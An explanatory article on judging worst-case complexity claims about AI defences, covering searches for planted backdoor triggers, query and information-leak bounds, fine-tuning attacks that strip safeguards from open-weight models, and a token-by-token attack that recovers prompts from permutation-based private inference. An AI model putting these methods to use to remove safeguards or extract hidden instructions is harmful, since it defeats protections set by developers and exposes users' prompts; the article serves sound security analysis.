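# How to check a worst-case complexity claim about an AI defence

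## What a complexity claim about an AI defence says

Some defences for machine-learning systems come with a complexity claim, which is a mathematical claim that every attacker of a described kind must do at least a stated amount of work to break the defence. The defence may be a filter that screens prompts, a training method that makes an image classifier harder to fool, or a secret built into the model itself. A typical claim is that breaking the defence requires exponentially many evaluations. An evaluation, or query, is one run of the model on an input the attacker chooses, together with whatever answer the attacker can see.

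The practice comes from cryptography. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) recall in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that designers in the field's early days supported their algorithms with heuristic arguments, and people assumed an algorithm was secure until somebody broke it. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation it takes to solve a problem, later gave cryptographers exact definitions of security and proofs that breaking a system would mean solving a well-studied problem. Machine learning researchers now borrow both the definitions and the proof method.

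The quoted sentence sounds like a theorem, and sometimes a theorem does stand behind it. But nobody could prove or refute the sentence itself, because it leaves out most of what a proof needs. Written out, it has this form:

If assumption *H* holds, every attacker in class *A* with access *O* to the model needs at least *f(n)* resources, as measured by *C*, to find an element of the search space *S* that meets the winning condition *W*, except with probability *d*.

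### A model with one secret trigger

Suppose a language model behaves well on every input except one. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary has 32,000 of them. It misbehaves when the prompt is one particular string of five tokens, and never otherwise. Whoever planted this string, the trigger, picked it at random and kept it secret. The attacker can submit strings and learns one thing about each: yes, the model misbehaved, or no, it did not. (In research on planted triggers, "attacker" usually means the person who planted one. Here it means the person searching, since the claim concerns the cost of the search.)

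There are $32{,}000^5$ strings of five tokens, or about $3.4 \times 10^{22}$. Each "no" rules out one string and gives no information about the rest, so an attacker who never repeats a string needs about $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ queries on average, half the total. At a million queries a second, that would take about 500 million years. An attacker who draws strings at random and keeps no record needs twice as many queries on average. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that random sampling takes an average of $1/\varepsilon$ queries to hit a trigger that turns up with probability $\varepsilon$, and here $1/\varepsilon$ is $3.4 \times 10^{22}$.

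Cleverness does not help. Until the first "yes", every answer is the same, so even a strategy that adapts to the answers amounts to a list of strings that the attacker could have written down beforehand. The trigger is among the first $q$ entries of that list with probability at most $q/32{,}000^5$. This gives a claim with its slots filled:

> Every attacker who sees only yes/no answers and makes at most *q* queries submits the trigger with probability at most *q*/32,000<sup>5</sup>, however much computing power they have.

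With $q = 3.4 \times 10^{16}$, the chance is about one in a million. The slot for *H* is empty because the argument does not rely on any unproved statement about hard problems.

If a claim leaves out *A* and *O*, readers can't tell whether it covers an attacker who has downloaded the model. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers, while a white-box attacker also has its weights and code, and might find the trigger there without any queries. Villa and colleagues record this difference in their formal definition as a yes-or-no flag, alongside flags for tampering with the training data or with the text the model receives in use. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) treats black-box and white-box access as two ends of a spectrum, since an attacker with unlimited queries ends up knowing the whole function. According to *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), the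 number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the information that each answer leaks.

Without *S* and *W*, it is unclear whether the attacker is looking for the exact trigger, any input that makes the model misbehave, or only evidence that a trigger exists. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, distinguishes reconstructing the rule that recognises triggers from detecting that such a rule exists, eliciting a single trigger, and removing the behaviour without identifying the rule. A proof that one of these tasks is hard does not necessarily apply to the others. The attacker's goal also includes a threshold for success. Głuch and Urbanke study attackers who slightly change inputs so that a classifier mislabels them, and they count an attack as successful if it causes at least half the error that an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier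 could cause. If the threshold were a tenth instead of half, an attacker might need fewer queries.

If a claim leaves *C* blank, readers can't tell which of the attacker's resources it counts. A bound on queries, for example, doesn't count the computation an attacker does between them. *f* also means little unless the claim names *n*, the quantity that grows. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a trigger of length $k$, there are $V^k$ possible triggers. This number grows exponentially with the trigger length, but if the length is fixed at five and the vocabulary grows, it is $V^5$, which is polynomial. Both descriptions fit the same model, with the same $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers.

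The probability *d* matters because an attacker can always guess right the first time, so a claim that allows no exception is usually false. Omitting *H* turns "hard if a certain problem is hard" into an unconditional "hard".

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and growth

One working method is enough to establish an upper bound on the work an attack requires. For example, trying every string finds the trigger in at most $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ queries. A lower bound is a proof that no method in some stated class succeeds with less than a given amount of work. A security claim needs a lower bound, which is much harder to prove because it has to cover attacks that nobody has thought of.

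For searches like the one for the trigger, the upper and lower bounds almost match. *From Bits to Mixed-Radix Keys* (2026), a paper on a cipher, proves this for attackers who test candidate keys one at a time and get a yes or no. In the worst case they need one query fewer than there are candidates, since the last candidate needs no test. More often the gap between the bounds is wide. One example is the permanent, a number calculated from an $n \times n$ table of numbers, much like the determinant but without the minus signs. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that computing it takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the lower bounds are still less than exponential, while the best known method takes about $2^n$ operations. The true number of operations needed could lie anywhere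 between.

"Polynomial" and "exponential" describe how the work a task requires grows with $n$. Polynomial work is at most some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^5$. Exponential work, such as $2^n$, has $n$ in the exponent, so each increase of 1 in $n$ multiplies the work. At $n = 10$, $n^2$ is 100 and $2^n$ is 1,024. At $n = 100$, they are 10,000 and roughly $10^{30}$. Every exponential eventually overtakes every polynomial, but this may happen only at very large $n$. For example, at $n = 100$, $1.1^n$ is still below 14,000, while $n^{10}$ is already $10^{20}$.

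Three symbols express such comparisons while ignoring constant factors and small sizes. A function $f(n)$ is $O(g(n))$, read "big-O of $g$", if for large $n$ it is at most some positive constant times $g(n)$. It is $\Omega(g(n))$, "big-Omega", if it is at least some positive constant times $g(n)$, and $\Theta(g(n))$, "big-Theta", if both hold. So $3n^2 + 50n$ is $O(n^2)$ and $\Omega(n^2)$, and also, correctly but less usefully, $O(2^n)$. Because big-O gives only an upper bound, the claim that attacking a defence "takes $O(2^n)$ time" would be true even if the attack finished in ten steps.

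### P, NP and 3-SAT

Most claims about computing time, rather than queries, use a small set of terms. P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes/no problems where, whenever the answer is yes, there is a solution that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody has proved that NP contains any others. Aaronson puts the chance that it does at 96 per cent.

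The standard example is 3-SAT. An instance has $n$ true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each mention at most three of them, such as "*x* is true or *y* is false or *z* is true". The problem is to decide whether some setting of the variables satisfies every condition. Checking a proposed setting is quick. Finding one by trying every setting takes at most $2^n$ steps, and *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes an algorithm from 1985 that replaces the 2 with about 1.62. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself, as 3-SAT is.

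NP-hardness compares problems. It does not specify how many steps a problem takes, or even imply that the number is exponential. The exponential time hypothesis says that 3-SAT, which is NP-hard, needs exponential time, but Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and a parallel result from OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Here $2^{o(n)}$ means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$. No polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT is known, and the new algorithms may have no practical use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

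Nobody has proved that 3-SAT lies outside P, and the usual explanation is that a proof would have to exclude every fast procedure, including those that do no searching. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately silly procedure for finding out whether a network contains a large group of points that all link to one another. The procedure computes certain numbers (eigenvalues) from the network's table of links and checks whether two of them, at positions given by prime numbers, are far enough apart. This does not work, but a proof that P differs from NP still has to exclude it. Showing that there are a huge number of candidate solutions does not exclude any of these procedures.

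In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) show that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, can compute any 3-SAT formula. They conclude that deciding whether a small change to an input will alter such a network's output is NP-complete. They also present a defence, Counter-Attack, which runs its own attack on each incoming input to measure how much change the classification can withstand. They prove that if this internal attack is exact, fooling the defence with changes larger than the distance it checks is harder still, in a class that theorists believe lies above NP. These are worst-case results about networks chosen for the proofs. Marro and Lombardi do not consider how likely training is to produce such networks, so the theorems do not establish how many steps it would take to attack any particular trained classifier.

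### Three kinds of claim

The claim that "breaking this defence requires exponentially many evaluations" may rest on an unconditional bound on the number of queries. The trigger claim is one such bound, and the cipher bound in *From Bits to Mixed-Radix Keys* is another. These bounds hold whether or not P equals NP, because they restrict only the questions and answers, not the attacker's computing power. Głuch and Urbanke, for example, prove their main theorem by counting possible attacks. After $q$ yes/no answers there are at most $2^q$ different records of the conversation, so the attacker can end up with at most $2^q$ different attacks. If any single attack works on at most a fraction $p$ of the classifiers that training might have produced, then succeeding 99 per cent of the time requires $2^q \times p$ to be at least 0.99, which means at least $\log_2(0.99/p)$ queries. For a classifier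 that labels each point like its nearest training example, on a simple task in two dimensions, they get a lower bound proportional to the number of training examples, which is far from exponential.

A second kind of claim is conditional on a hardness assumption. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, start from a classifier that small changes can fool and attach to every input a short digital signature, a string that is easy to check but that only the holder of a secret key can easily produce. The new classifier rejects any input whose signature fails the check. An attacker who alters the input must now forge a signature, which no polynomial-time attacker can do unless the signature scheme is insecure. An attacker with unlimited time can try every short signature until one passes. Some such assumption is unavoidable here,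 because Garg and colleagues also prove that if a classifier resists time-limited attackers better than unlimited ones, and the data are easy to sample, then some problems in NP are hard on average. A paper can make both kinds of claim. Srivastava's query bounds need no hardness assumption, but a further theorem, that no polynomial-time tester can tell a certain unsafe model from a safe one, assumes that some functions are infeasible to reverse without a secret.

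Sometimes, though, the claim rests only on a report that the best known attack is slow. Researchers tried the attacks they knew, and these failed or took too long. That is useful evidence, but it gives only an upper bound on how hard the defence is to break, and the next attack can lower it. Marro and Lombardi list several defences that later attacks defeated, including defensive distillation, a training method from 2016 that other researchers broke the same year. They observe that small adjustments to existing attacks are often enough to break a defence.

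Even a fully specified claim can be false. Kaneko defines a planted trigger rule as cryptographically hidden if every polynomial-time searcher, given the model's weights and a moderate number of labelled examples, has only a negligible probability of reconstructing the rule. Kaneko then proves that no rule planted purely through the labels of training examples can meet this definition, because the training run itself learns the rule from examples, and a searcher with as many examples can repeat the run.

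Checking a complexity claim therefore involves three questions. The first is whether the stated difficulty follows from the premises. For the trigger it does, and the proof takes only a few lines. The second is whether the assumptions are true. The trigger claim needs no hardness assumption, but it does need the string to be random. If someone chose a memorable English phrase, there are far fewer candidates than $3.4 \times 10^{22}$. The third is whether the model of the attack matches the deployed system. If the real interface also returns token probabilities, or someone has leaked the weights, the yes/no theorem is still correct but does not apply to that system.

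## The attacker: what they can see, know and do

The bound for the secret trigger holds for an attacker who gets a yes or a no for each string they try and knows nothing else about the trigger. The proof uses both conditions. Every wrong string gets the same answer, so the attacker's queries amount to a list fixed in advance. The attacker knows nothing else about the trigger, so a list of $q$ strings contains it with probability at most $q/N$, where $N = 32{,}000^5$ is the number of possible triggers.

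An attacker who tosses coins to choose queries follows fixed rules once the coins have landed. The bound holds for every set of fixed rules, so it also holds on average over the coin tosses.

### Richer answers

Suppose each "no" also shows which of the five positions hold the right token. The attacker can try all 32,000 tokens in the first position, keep the right one, then move on to the next, which takes at most $5 \times 32{,}000 = 160{,}000$ queries. Trying the same token in all five positions at once cuts this to 32,000. At a million queries a second, even the slower method finishes in under a fifth of a second, while the yes/no search took about 500 million years. The model and the trigger are the same, but the proof fails because wrong strings no longer all get the same answer, so the attacker can use each answer to choose the next query. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a trigger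 of length $k$, the number of queries drops from $V^k$ to $kV$, which is no longer exponential in the length.

A numerical score can be just as damaging. If the model returns only the number of correct positions, the attacker can work through one position at a time, and 160,000 queries are still enough. But a score helps the attacker only if it differs between wrong strings. If the model returned the same ten-digit number for every wrong string, the same proof would still hold.

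A gradient is a list of numbers showing how a score would respond to a small change in each part of the input. In the trigger example, it has one entry for each token in each position, or 160,000 entries. If the score simply adds up the correct positions, five entries are 1 and the rest are 0, so the attacker can read the trigger from one gradient instead of searching for it. Trained networks are rarely this simple. Their gradients describe only small changes around the current input, which may lead nowhere near the trigger. Where the score is flat, the gradient is zero and the attacker learns nothing from it.

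An attacker who has the weights no longer depends on the model's answers. The proof fails because they can learn about the trigger before writing their list. If the code compares each prompt with a stored copy of the trigger, they can read the trigger there without making any queries. If it stores only a scrambled fingerprint of the trigger, they may still face a long search, but they can run it on their own computer, so the limit is running time rather than the number of queries.

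The word "query" also needs a definition. Angluin, in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), studied learners who try to identify an unknown set by asking questions about it. A membership query asks whether one item belongs to the set, which is all the yes/no attacker can do. An equivalence query submits a guess at the whole set, and if the guess is wrong, the answer includes a counterexample, which is an item that belongs to one of the two sets but not the other. One equivalence query is enough to find the trigger, because the attacker can guess that the set of triggers is empty, and the only counterexample is the trigger itself.

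### Bits leaked per query

Most real interfaces fall somewhere between a bare yes/no and full access to the weights, so it helps to measure how much information each answer reveals, in bits. A yes/no answer carries one bit when yes and no are equally likely, and it then halves the number of candidates. Picking out one trigger among $N$ takes about 75 bits, so an attacker who could ask questions that split the remaining candidates in half would need about 75 answers. Asking "Is it this string?" reveals far less, only about $2.3 \times 10^{-21}$ bits on average, because the answer is almost certain to be no.

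*Bits Leaked per Query* gives a lower bound in these terms. Suppose the secret is one of $K$ equally likely candidates, each answer leaks $I$ bits about it, and the attacker accepts a probability $\varepsilon$ of failing. They then need at least

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}$$

queries. For the trigger, with $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, this comes to $3.2 \times 10^{22}$ queries, or 97 per cent of an exhaustive search. The direct proof gives nearly the same number.

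When $K$ is large, the paper shortens the formula to $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ is about 20 bits, so an attacker needs at least 20 queries if each answer leaks one bit, 200 if it leaks a tenth of a bit, and 2,000 if it leaks a hundredth. The paper also states the short formula for secrets with only two possible values, but it fails there because one clear answer can settle a yes/no question, while the formula gives a minimum of 20. The short formula is safe to use once there are more than about two million candidates.

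For answers that carry almost no information about success, the paper's introduction gives the number of queries as roughly $1/\varepsilon$, here a million, without a proof. A million is right for blind guessing if one guess in a million succeeds, but then $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a guess works. In the theorem, $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the whole attack fails. The two can be very different. For the trigger, getting the failure rate down to one in a million takes almost all of the $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ queries.

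The paper also compared the theory with attacks on seven language models. The attackers tried to extract hidden instructions, get past safety training, or recover text the model was supposed to have forgotten. If the number of queries is inversely proportional to the leak, their log-log plot is a line of slope −1. For attacks that adjusted to each answer, the average slopes for the seven models ran from −1.03 to −0.97. Only one model had any task with a slope that differed from −1 at the 5 per cent significance level, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 21 regressions. Attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries. Seeing token probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and seeing the model's written reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

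This is good evidence for the inverse relation, but it does not make the line a guaranteed minimum, because the points come from attacks that already existed. The leak is also an estimate, and the estimators tend to underestimate it, which makes the calculated minimum too high.

### Lower bounds for trained classifiers

A planted trigger is an artificial target. Theorists studying classifiers that small changes to an input can fool had mostly asked whether such changes exist, according to *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020). The paper instead defines how many queries an attacker needs to find them, as a function of how many inputs the attacker wants to change.

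Głuch and Urbanke proved lower bounds on the number of queries an attacker needs against two learning methods. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the data distribution and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples. The bounds depend on that last condition. An attacker who also had the examples could rebuild the classifier without any queries if the learning algorithm made no random choices. The bounds therefore give no assurance to a developer who trains on a public dataset with a public, deterministic recipe.

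One bound concerns data on two parallel line segments in the plane, one for each class. The classifier gives each point the label of the nearest of its $2m$ training examples, and the attacker may move a point by a tenth of the gap between the segments. The attacker needs on the order of $m$ queries. The theorem covers attackers who want a fraction $1 - \lambda$ of the possible error, where $\lambda$ is an unspecified number between 0 and 1, rather than the half used in Głuch and Urbanke's general definition. The bound depends on the learning method. If the classifier were a straight line, the attacker could locate two points on it by repeated halving, and the number of queries would not grow with $m$.

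The other bound concerns a small network that classifies points on two concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions. The network's boundary between the classes is always an ellipsoid. Głuch and Urbanke prove that an attacker needs on the order of $d$ queries, but only for a simplified model in which the network's errors form a single cap at a random place on one of the spheres. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. They expect about $d^2$ queries to be enough, since about $d^2$ numbers describe an ellipsoid.

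Both bounds are linear, the first in the number of training examples and the second in the dimension $d$. With a million training examples, and assuming the unstated constant is 1, an attacker who sends a million queries a second reaches the first bound in one second. Earlier experiments on the spheres used 500 dimensions, so the second bound means something like 500 queries. An exponential bound of $2^d$ would mean about $3 \times 10^{150}$. Głuch and Urbanke mention a bound exponential in $d$ only as a goal that would "arguably solve the adversarial robustness problem".

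A bound that is linear in the number of training examples $m$ can look exponential when it is restated in terms of the dimension $d$. The theorem covers only the plane, and its extension to higher dimensions is another conjecture. If the extension holds, a bound of order $m$ could be exponential in $d$ on the spheres, because a nearest-neighbour classifier might need $2^{\Theta(d \log d)}$ training examples there. But the defender would then have to collect exponentially many examples, so the defence would take about as much work as the attack.

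### Bounds that hold for one attack procedure

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further, and a short run of this fine-tuning can remove its safeguards. The effort an attack takes is usually measured in training steps. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to increase the number of steps needed by filtering text on potentially dangerous biology out of the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and these resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had lasted less than a tenth as long.

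These are measurements of the attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tried. To turn such a result into a lower bound, someone has to specify which other attacks it covers. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, do this with a definition. Let $\tau(\theta; A)$ be the number of updates that attack $A$ needs to recover the unwanted ability from released weights $\theta$. A certificate is a number $B$, calculated from some property of the release, such that

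$$B \le \inf_{A \in \mathcal{F}} \tau(\theta; A)$$

for a stated family of attacks $\mathcal{F}$. The right-hand side is the time that the fastest attack in the family takes. If the family contains a single attack, with its training algorithm, step sizes and choice of trainable weights all fixed, the certificate is attack-relative. A robust certificate has to hold for every attack in a larger family. Adding attacks can only lower the right-hand side, so a correct attack-relative certificate may be worthless against an attacker who changes one setting.

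An attacker may be able to recover harmful material quickly even when a model's outputs reveal nothing about it. Rosati and colleagues show this with a model that has one adjustable number, $a$. The input $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the correct answer is $x$, and the model predicts $ax$. Its developer releases it with $a = 0$, so every prediction is 0 and carries no information about the correct answer. Fine-tuning minimises the error $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, whose slope at $a = 0$ is $-1$. A single update with step size 1 moves $a$ to 1, which makes every prediction correct. So a certificate based only on how much information the outputs reveal cannot guarantee that recovery takes more than one update, unless it excludes models or attacks like these.

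The converse also fails, because recovery times can differ when the information is the same. In another small construction, a model trains on one harmful example, whose label is $+1$ or $-1$, and on a series of safe examples with label 0. Each later safe example shrinks the harmful example's effect on the model's single parameter but never changes the parameter's sign, so anyone who reads the parameter can still tell which label the harmful example had. With a training step size of 0.5, a fine-tuning step size of 0.1 and a target error of 0.01, recovery takes 12 updates if the harmful example came last and 19 if ten safe examples followed it.

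Rosati and colleagues then returned to the models from *Deep Ignorance* and fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered one on multiple-choice biology questions. They did three runs of 293 updates each and recorded when accuracy on the training questions first reached 60 per cent. They repeated the test with the weights rewritten so that each model computed exactly the same function but responded differently to training.

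| Model | Median updates to 60% accuracy | Final accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 45.3% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to train slowly | 225 | 42.7% |
| Filtered, rewritten to train quickly | 125 | 54.0% |

The slowed-down unfiltered model looks more resistant than the filtered one, although nobody removed any data from its training. In a single run on a much smaller model that had undergone unlearning, a rewriting cut recovery from 280 steps to 25.

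Rosati and colleagues' evidence supports their conclusion that filtering may still be useful but removing information cannot certify resistance by itself. It does not quite support their broader claim that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights happen to be written. After the weights are rewritten, the filtered model still trails by six points on unseen questions, though with three runs the gap could be noise, and a test of 293 updates cannot show what happens over 10,000.

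Some of the same researchers had already found this limit in a defence of their own. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a change to the weights that provably slows standard kinds of training. They also prove that an attacker who knows enough can restore fast training, but doing so makes the model proportionally larger.

Tests with a fixed attack tend to make a defence look stronger than it is, for the same reason. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, searching over 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Every model, including five with added defences, failed against at least one attack that left its general abilities largely intact. The paper also cites a review of earlier work, which found that papers proposing defences often report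 resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best defences withstood several hundred. These tests examined training to refuse harmful requests, so they are not evidence about filtered data.

### What a claim must state about the attacker

A claim has to describe the attacker's access in full. That includes everything the attacker can learn from an answer, including unintended information such as how long the model took to reply. It also includes whether a query limit applies to each account or to all accounts together, since with a per-account limit an attacker with a thousand accounts can send a thousand times as many queries.

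Prior knowledge covers the training data, the learning algorithm, how the secret was chosen, and any known input-output pairs. If the attacker knows that the trigger is one of 100 million common phrases, the yes/no proof still works, but with $N = 10^8$. At a million queries a second, the search takes at most 100 seconds.

The claim should also state whether attackers may adapt by choosing each query after seeing the previous answers. Adapting doesn't help in the yes/no search, but it can help a great deal when answers carry more information. In the experiments in *Bits Leaked per Query*, attacks that used queries prepared in advance had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26, far from the −1 of the adaptive attacks. They needed many more queries and could not fully use the leaked information. A defender who tested only with prepared queries would badly overestimate how many queries an attack needs.

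Randomness can help an attacker when the secret is not random. Suppose a function has $n$ possible inputs, and the attacker must decide whether all its outputs are different or each occurs exactly twice. A deterministic attacker, who chooses queries by fixed rules, may need $n/2 + 1$ of them, because in the worst case the first $n/2$ outputs are all different. An attacker who picks inputs at random can expect to see a repeat, if one exists, after roughly $\sqrt{n}$ queries. For $n = 10^{12}$, that is about a million queries instead of 500 billion. So a bound for deterministic attackers does not automatically cover attackers who make random choices.

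The defence may use randomness too. Głuch and Urbanke describe a way to add it to any accurate classifier so that an attack is guaranteed to need a minimum number of queries. That minimum falls as the attacker is allowed to make larger changes. Ignoring constants, the guarantee reaches 100 queries in 500 dimensions only if the changes are limited to about 1/2,200 of the gap between the classes.

Finally, the claim must specify which procedures it covers, including combinations. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. Another safeguard helped against this, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing information.

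## The search space: why its size is not the cost of an attack

The secret trigger takes so many queries to find because each wrong guess rules out only one string. Many security claims omit this condition and rest on the number of candidates alone, as in "there are $2^n$ possible keys, so an attack takes $2^n$ steps." That follows only if no attack is faster than trying candidates one by one. The number of candidates normally gives only an upper bound on the work, and a security claim needs a lower bound.

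A shuffled pack of 52 cards can be in any of $52!$ orders ($52 \times 51 \times \dots \times 1$), or about $8 \times 10^{67}$. Merge sort, which sorts small piles and then merges them, doesn't have to try each order. It needs at most 249 comparisons between two cards, because one comparison can rule out about half of the remaining orders. The number of orders implies only a small lower bound here. With $k$ yes/no answers a sorter can tell apart at most $2^k$ orders, so no method can sort every pack in fewer than 226 comparisons. In general, $n$ items have $n!$ possible orders but can be sorted with roughly $n \log_2 n$ comparisons.

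Route planning is similar. A driver who crosses a grid of 20 by 20 blocks, heading only north or east, has about 138 billion routes to choose from. But the quickest route to any junction passes through the junction just south or west of it, so the driver can work out the best time to each junction in turn, looking at each of the 840 stretches of street once.

The number of possible keys doesn't determine how hard a cipher is to break. A newspaper cryptogram replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, which allows $26!$ keys, or about $2^{88}$. People still solve these puzzles by hand, because the letter that replaces the most common letter in the message is the most common letter in the puzzle. Nobody breaks DES, the American standard cipher of 1977, by hand, although it has only $2^{56}$ keys.

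### Private inference by shuffling

People who use a language model on somebody else's computers may want to hide their prompts from the operator. Cryptography can do this, but slowly. *CENTAUR* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that one run of BERT, a small language model, took 881 seconds under an existing cryptographic method. Several faster schemes therefore do part of the computation on unencrypted numbers shuffled into a secret order. The model represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, called a hidden state. Many of the model's operations treat all the entries alike, so a server can apply them to a shuffled vector, and somebody who knows the order can unshuffle the result. A vector with $d$ entries has $d!$ possible orders, or permutations.

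*PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases its security argument mainly on the number of possible permutations. The smallest objects it shuffles have more than $32!$ permutations, which is over $2^{117}$, and the others have at least $4096!$, which is over $2^{43250}$. The paper concludes that the chance of guessing the right permutation is negligible. This is correct, but it limits only attackers who guess. The paper also cites earlier studies in which shuffled vectors had almost no statistical relation to the originals, and it acknowledges that the scheme rests on a "non-standard security assumption".

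For Centaur, Luo and colleagues give a key space of $768!$, about $2^{6259}$, and observe that a computer performing $10^{18}$ operations a second could not search it. In their experiments, the best of three existing attacks for reconstructing text from GPT-2's hidden states scored 91 per cent for overlap with the original text when the vectors were in order, 6 per cent when they were shuffled and 4 per cent on random numbers. Attacks that searched for the permutation itself reached at most 15 per cent, or 28 per cent when the search could use the correct answer as a guide. Ritual's *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference* gives a reason to expect such failures: searching a large set of separate options is often much harder than searching a continuous range.

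This is evidence that the defence resists the attacks Luo and colleagues tried, and they concede that random permutation "cannot directly achieve theoretical security". But all of those attacks either ignored the shuffling or tried to recover the permutation, by searching for it or by looking for patterns in the entries that would reveal it.

### One known pair

Suppose an attacker knows that the vector (0.3, −1.2, 0.8, 0.1) became (0.8, 0.1, 0.3, −1.2). The 0.8 moved from third place to first and the 0.1 from fourth to second. Matching the other two numbers the same way gives the whole permutation. For longer vectors, the attacker records each number's position before sorting, sorts both lists, and pairs the numbers in order. Sorting 768 numbers takes roughly $768 \times \log_2 768$, or 7,400, comparisons, so sorting both lists takes under 15,000. If the scheme reuses the permutation, the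 attacker can then unshuffle everything else.

The method needs distinct entries. If two entries are equal, the attacker can't tell which one moved to which position, but can usually work it out with a second known vector.

*Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (Yuan, Zhang and Li, 2023) presents a scheme called STIP and puts the chance of guessing its permutation at $1/d!$. The paper also points out that a server with one known pair can recover the permutation by matching columns, unless two columns are identical. It protects the model's weights by shuffling them with additional permutations that only the developer knows. For users' data, it proposes changing the permutations periodically, or even after every use. Changing them after every use defeats the known-pair attack, because knowing an old permutation doesn't help recover a new one.

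Luo and colleagues argue instead that a token's hidden state depends on the text around it, so an attacker who knows its state in one sentence has only a rough idea of its state in another. That is a fair argument when the attacker doesn't know the surrounding text.

### Recovering the prompt without the permutation

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, get around this by rebuilding the surrounding text from the beginning. In most current language models, the hidden state at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it, so the first hidden state depends only on the first token. The attacker runs the model on every token in the vocabulary and keeps the one whose hidden state matches the observed one. They then try every token after it to find the second, and repeat this to the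 end of the prompt.

With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and $N$ in the prompt, there are $V^N$ possible prompts, but the attack takes at most $V \times N$ trials. For a vocabulary of 32,000 and a prompt of 50 tokens, that is at most 1.6 million trials instead of about $10^{225}$. Trying likely continuations first cuts the average to about 100 trials per position. A 50-token prompt then takes around two minutes.

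The attacker sorts both the candidate and the shuffled vector before comparing them. Sorting produces the same list whatever the permutation was, so the attacker doesn't have to search the $768!$ possible permutations, even if the scheme uses a new one for every vector. If the scheme also shuffles the order of the tokens, the attacker compares each candidate with every unmatched vector. Computers round numbers slightly differently, so the attack accepts a close match.

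Thomas and colleagues tested this on 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens, using hidden states from six layers each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. With both kinds of shuffling applied, they recovered between 97.6 and 99.9 per cent of the prompts exactly. The attack depends on different tokens producing distinguishable vectors even after sorting. If two candidate tokens had matched at every position, a 50-token prompt would have left $2^{50}$ possibilities, about $10^{15}$. Whether such collisions happen depends on the language model, not on the number of permutations.

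Thomas and colleagues conclude that PermLLM, STIP and Centaur are insecure, although they attacked shuffled hidden states and not running copies of the systems. The conclusion is well supported for STIP and Centaur, because the server in those systems has both the shuffled vectors and a shuffled copy of the weights, which it can run on candidate tokens. STIP withholds the table that turns tokens into their first vectors, but many models reuse that table as their output layer, and the server has a shuffled copy of that layer. Luo and colleagues list the shuffled table among the parameters that Centaur's server receives. The attack as described does not cover models such as BERT, in which a hidden state also depends on later tokens.

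The case against PermLLM is weaker. PermLLM sends the shuffled values to the user, who already knows the prompt, and Zheng and colleagues had already made this point in response to attacks that match candidate inputs. The user also doesn't have the weights unless the model is public. So the attack refutes the security argument based on the number of permutations, but it doesn't show that PermLLM reveals anyone's prompt when used as designed. For some operations, PermLLM also shuffles all the entries of all the vectors together, and Thomas and colleagues have not demonstrated an attack on that.

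The STIP and Centaur papers make a second argument from distance correlation, a statistical measure of how strongly two sets of data depend on each other. They cite a theorem that, on average over random weights, a vector has no higher distance correlation with a transformed and shuffled version of itself than with a single number computed from it, as evidence that the shuffled vector reveals little. But a single number can be enough to identify one token in a list of 32,000. Thomas and colleagues also prove that one pair of variables can have a lower distance correlation than another yet allow more accurate reconstruction.

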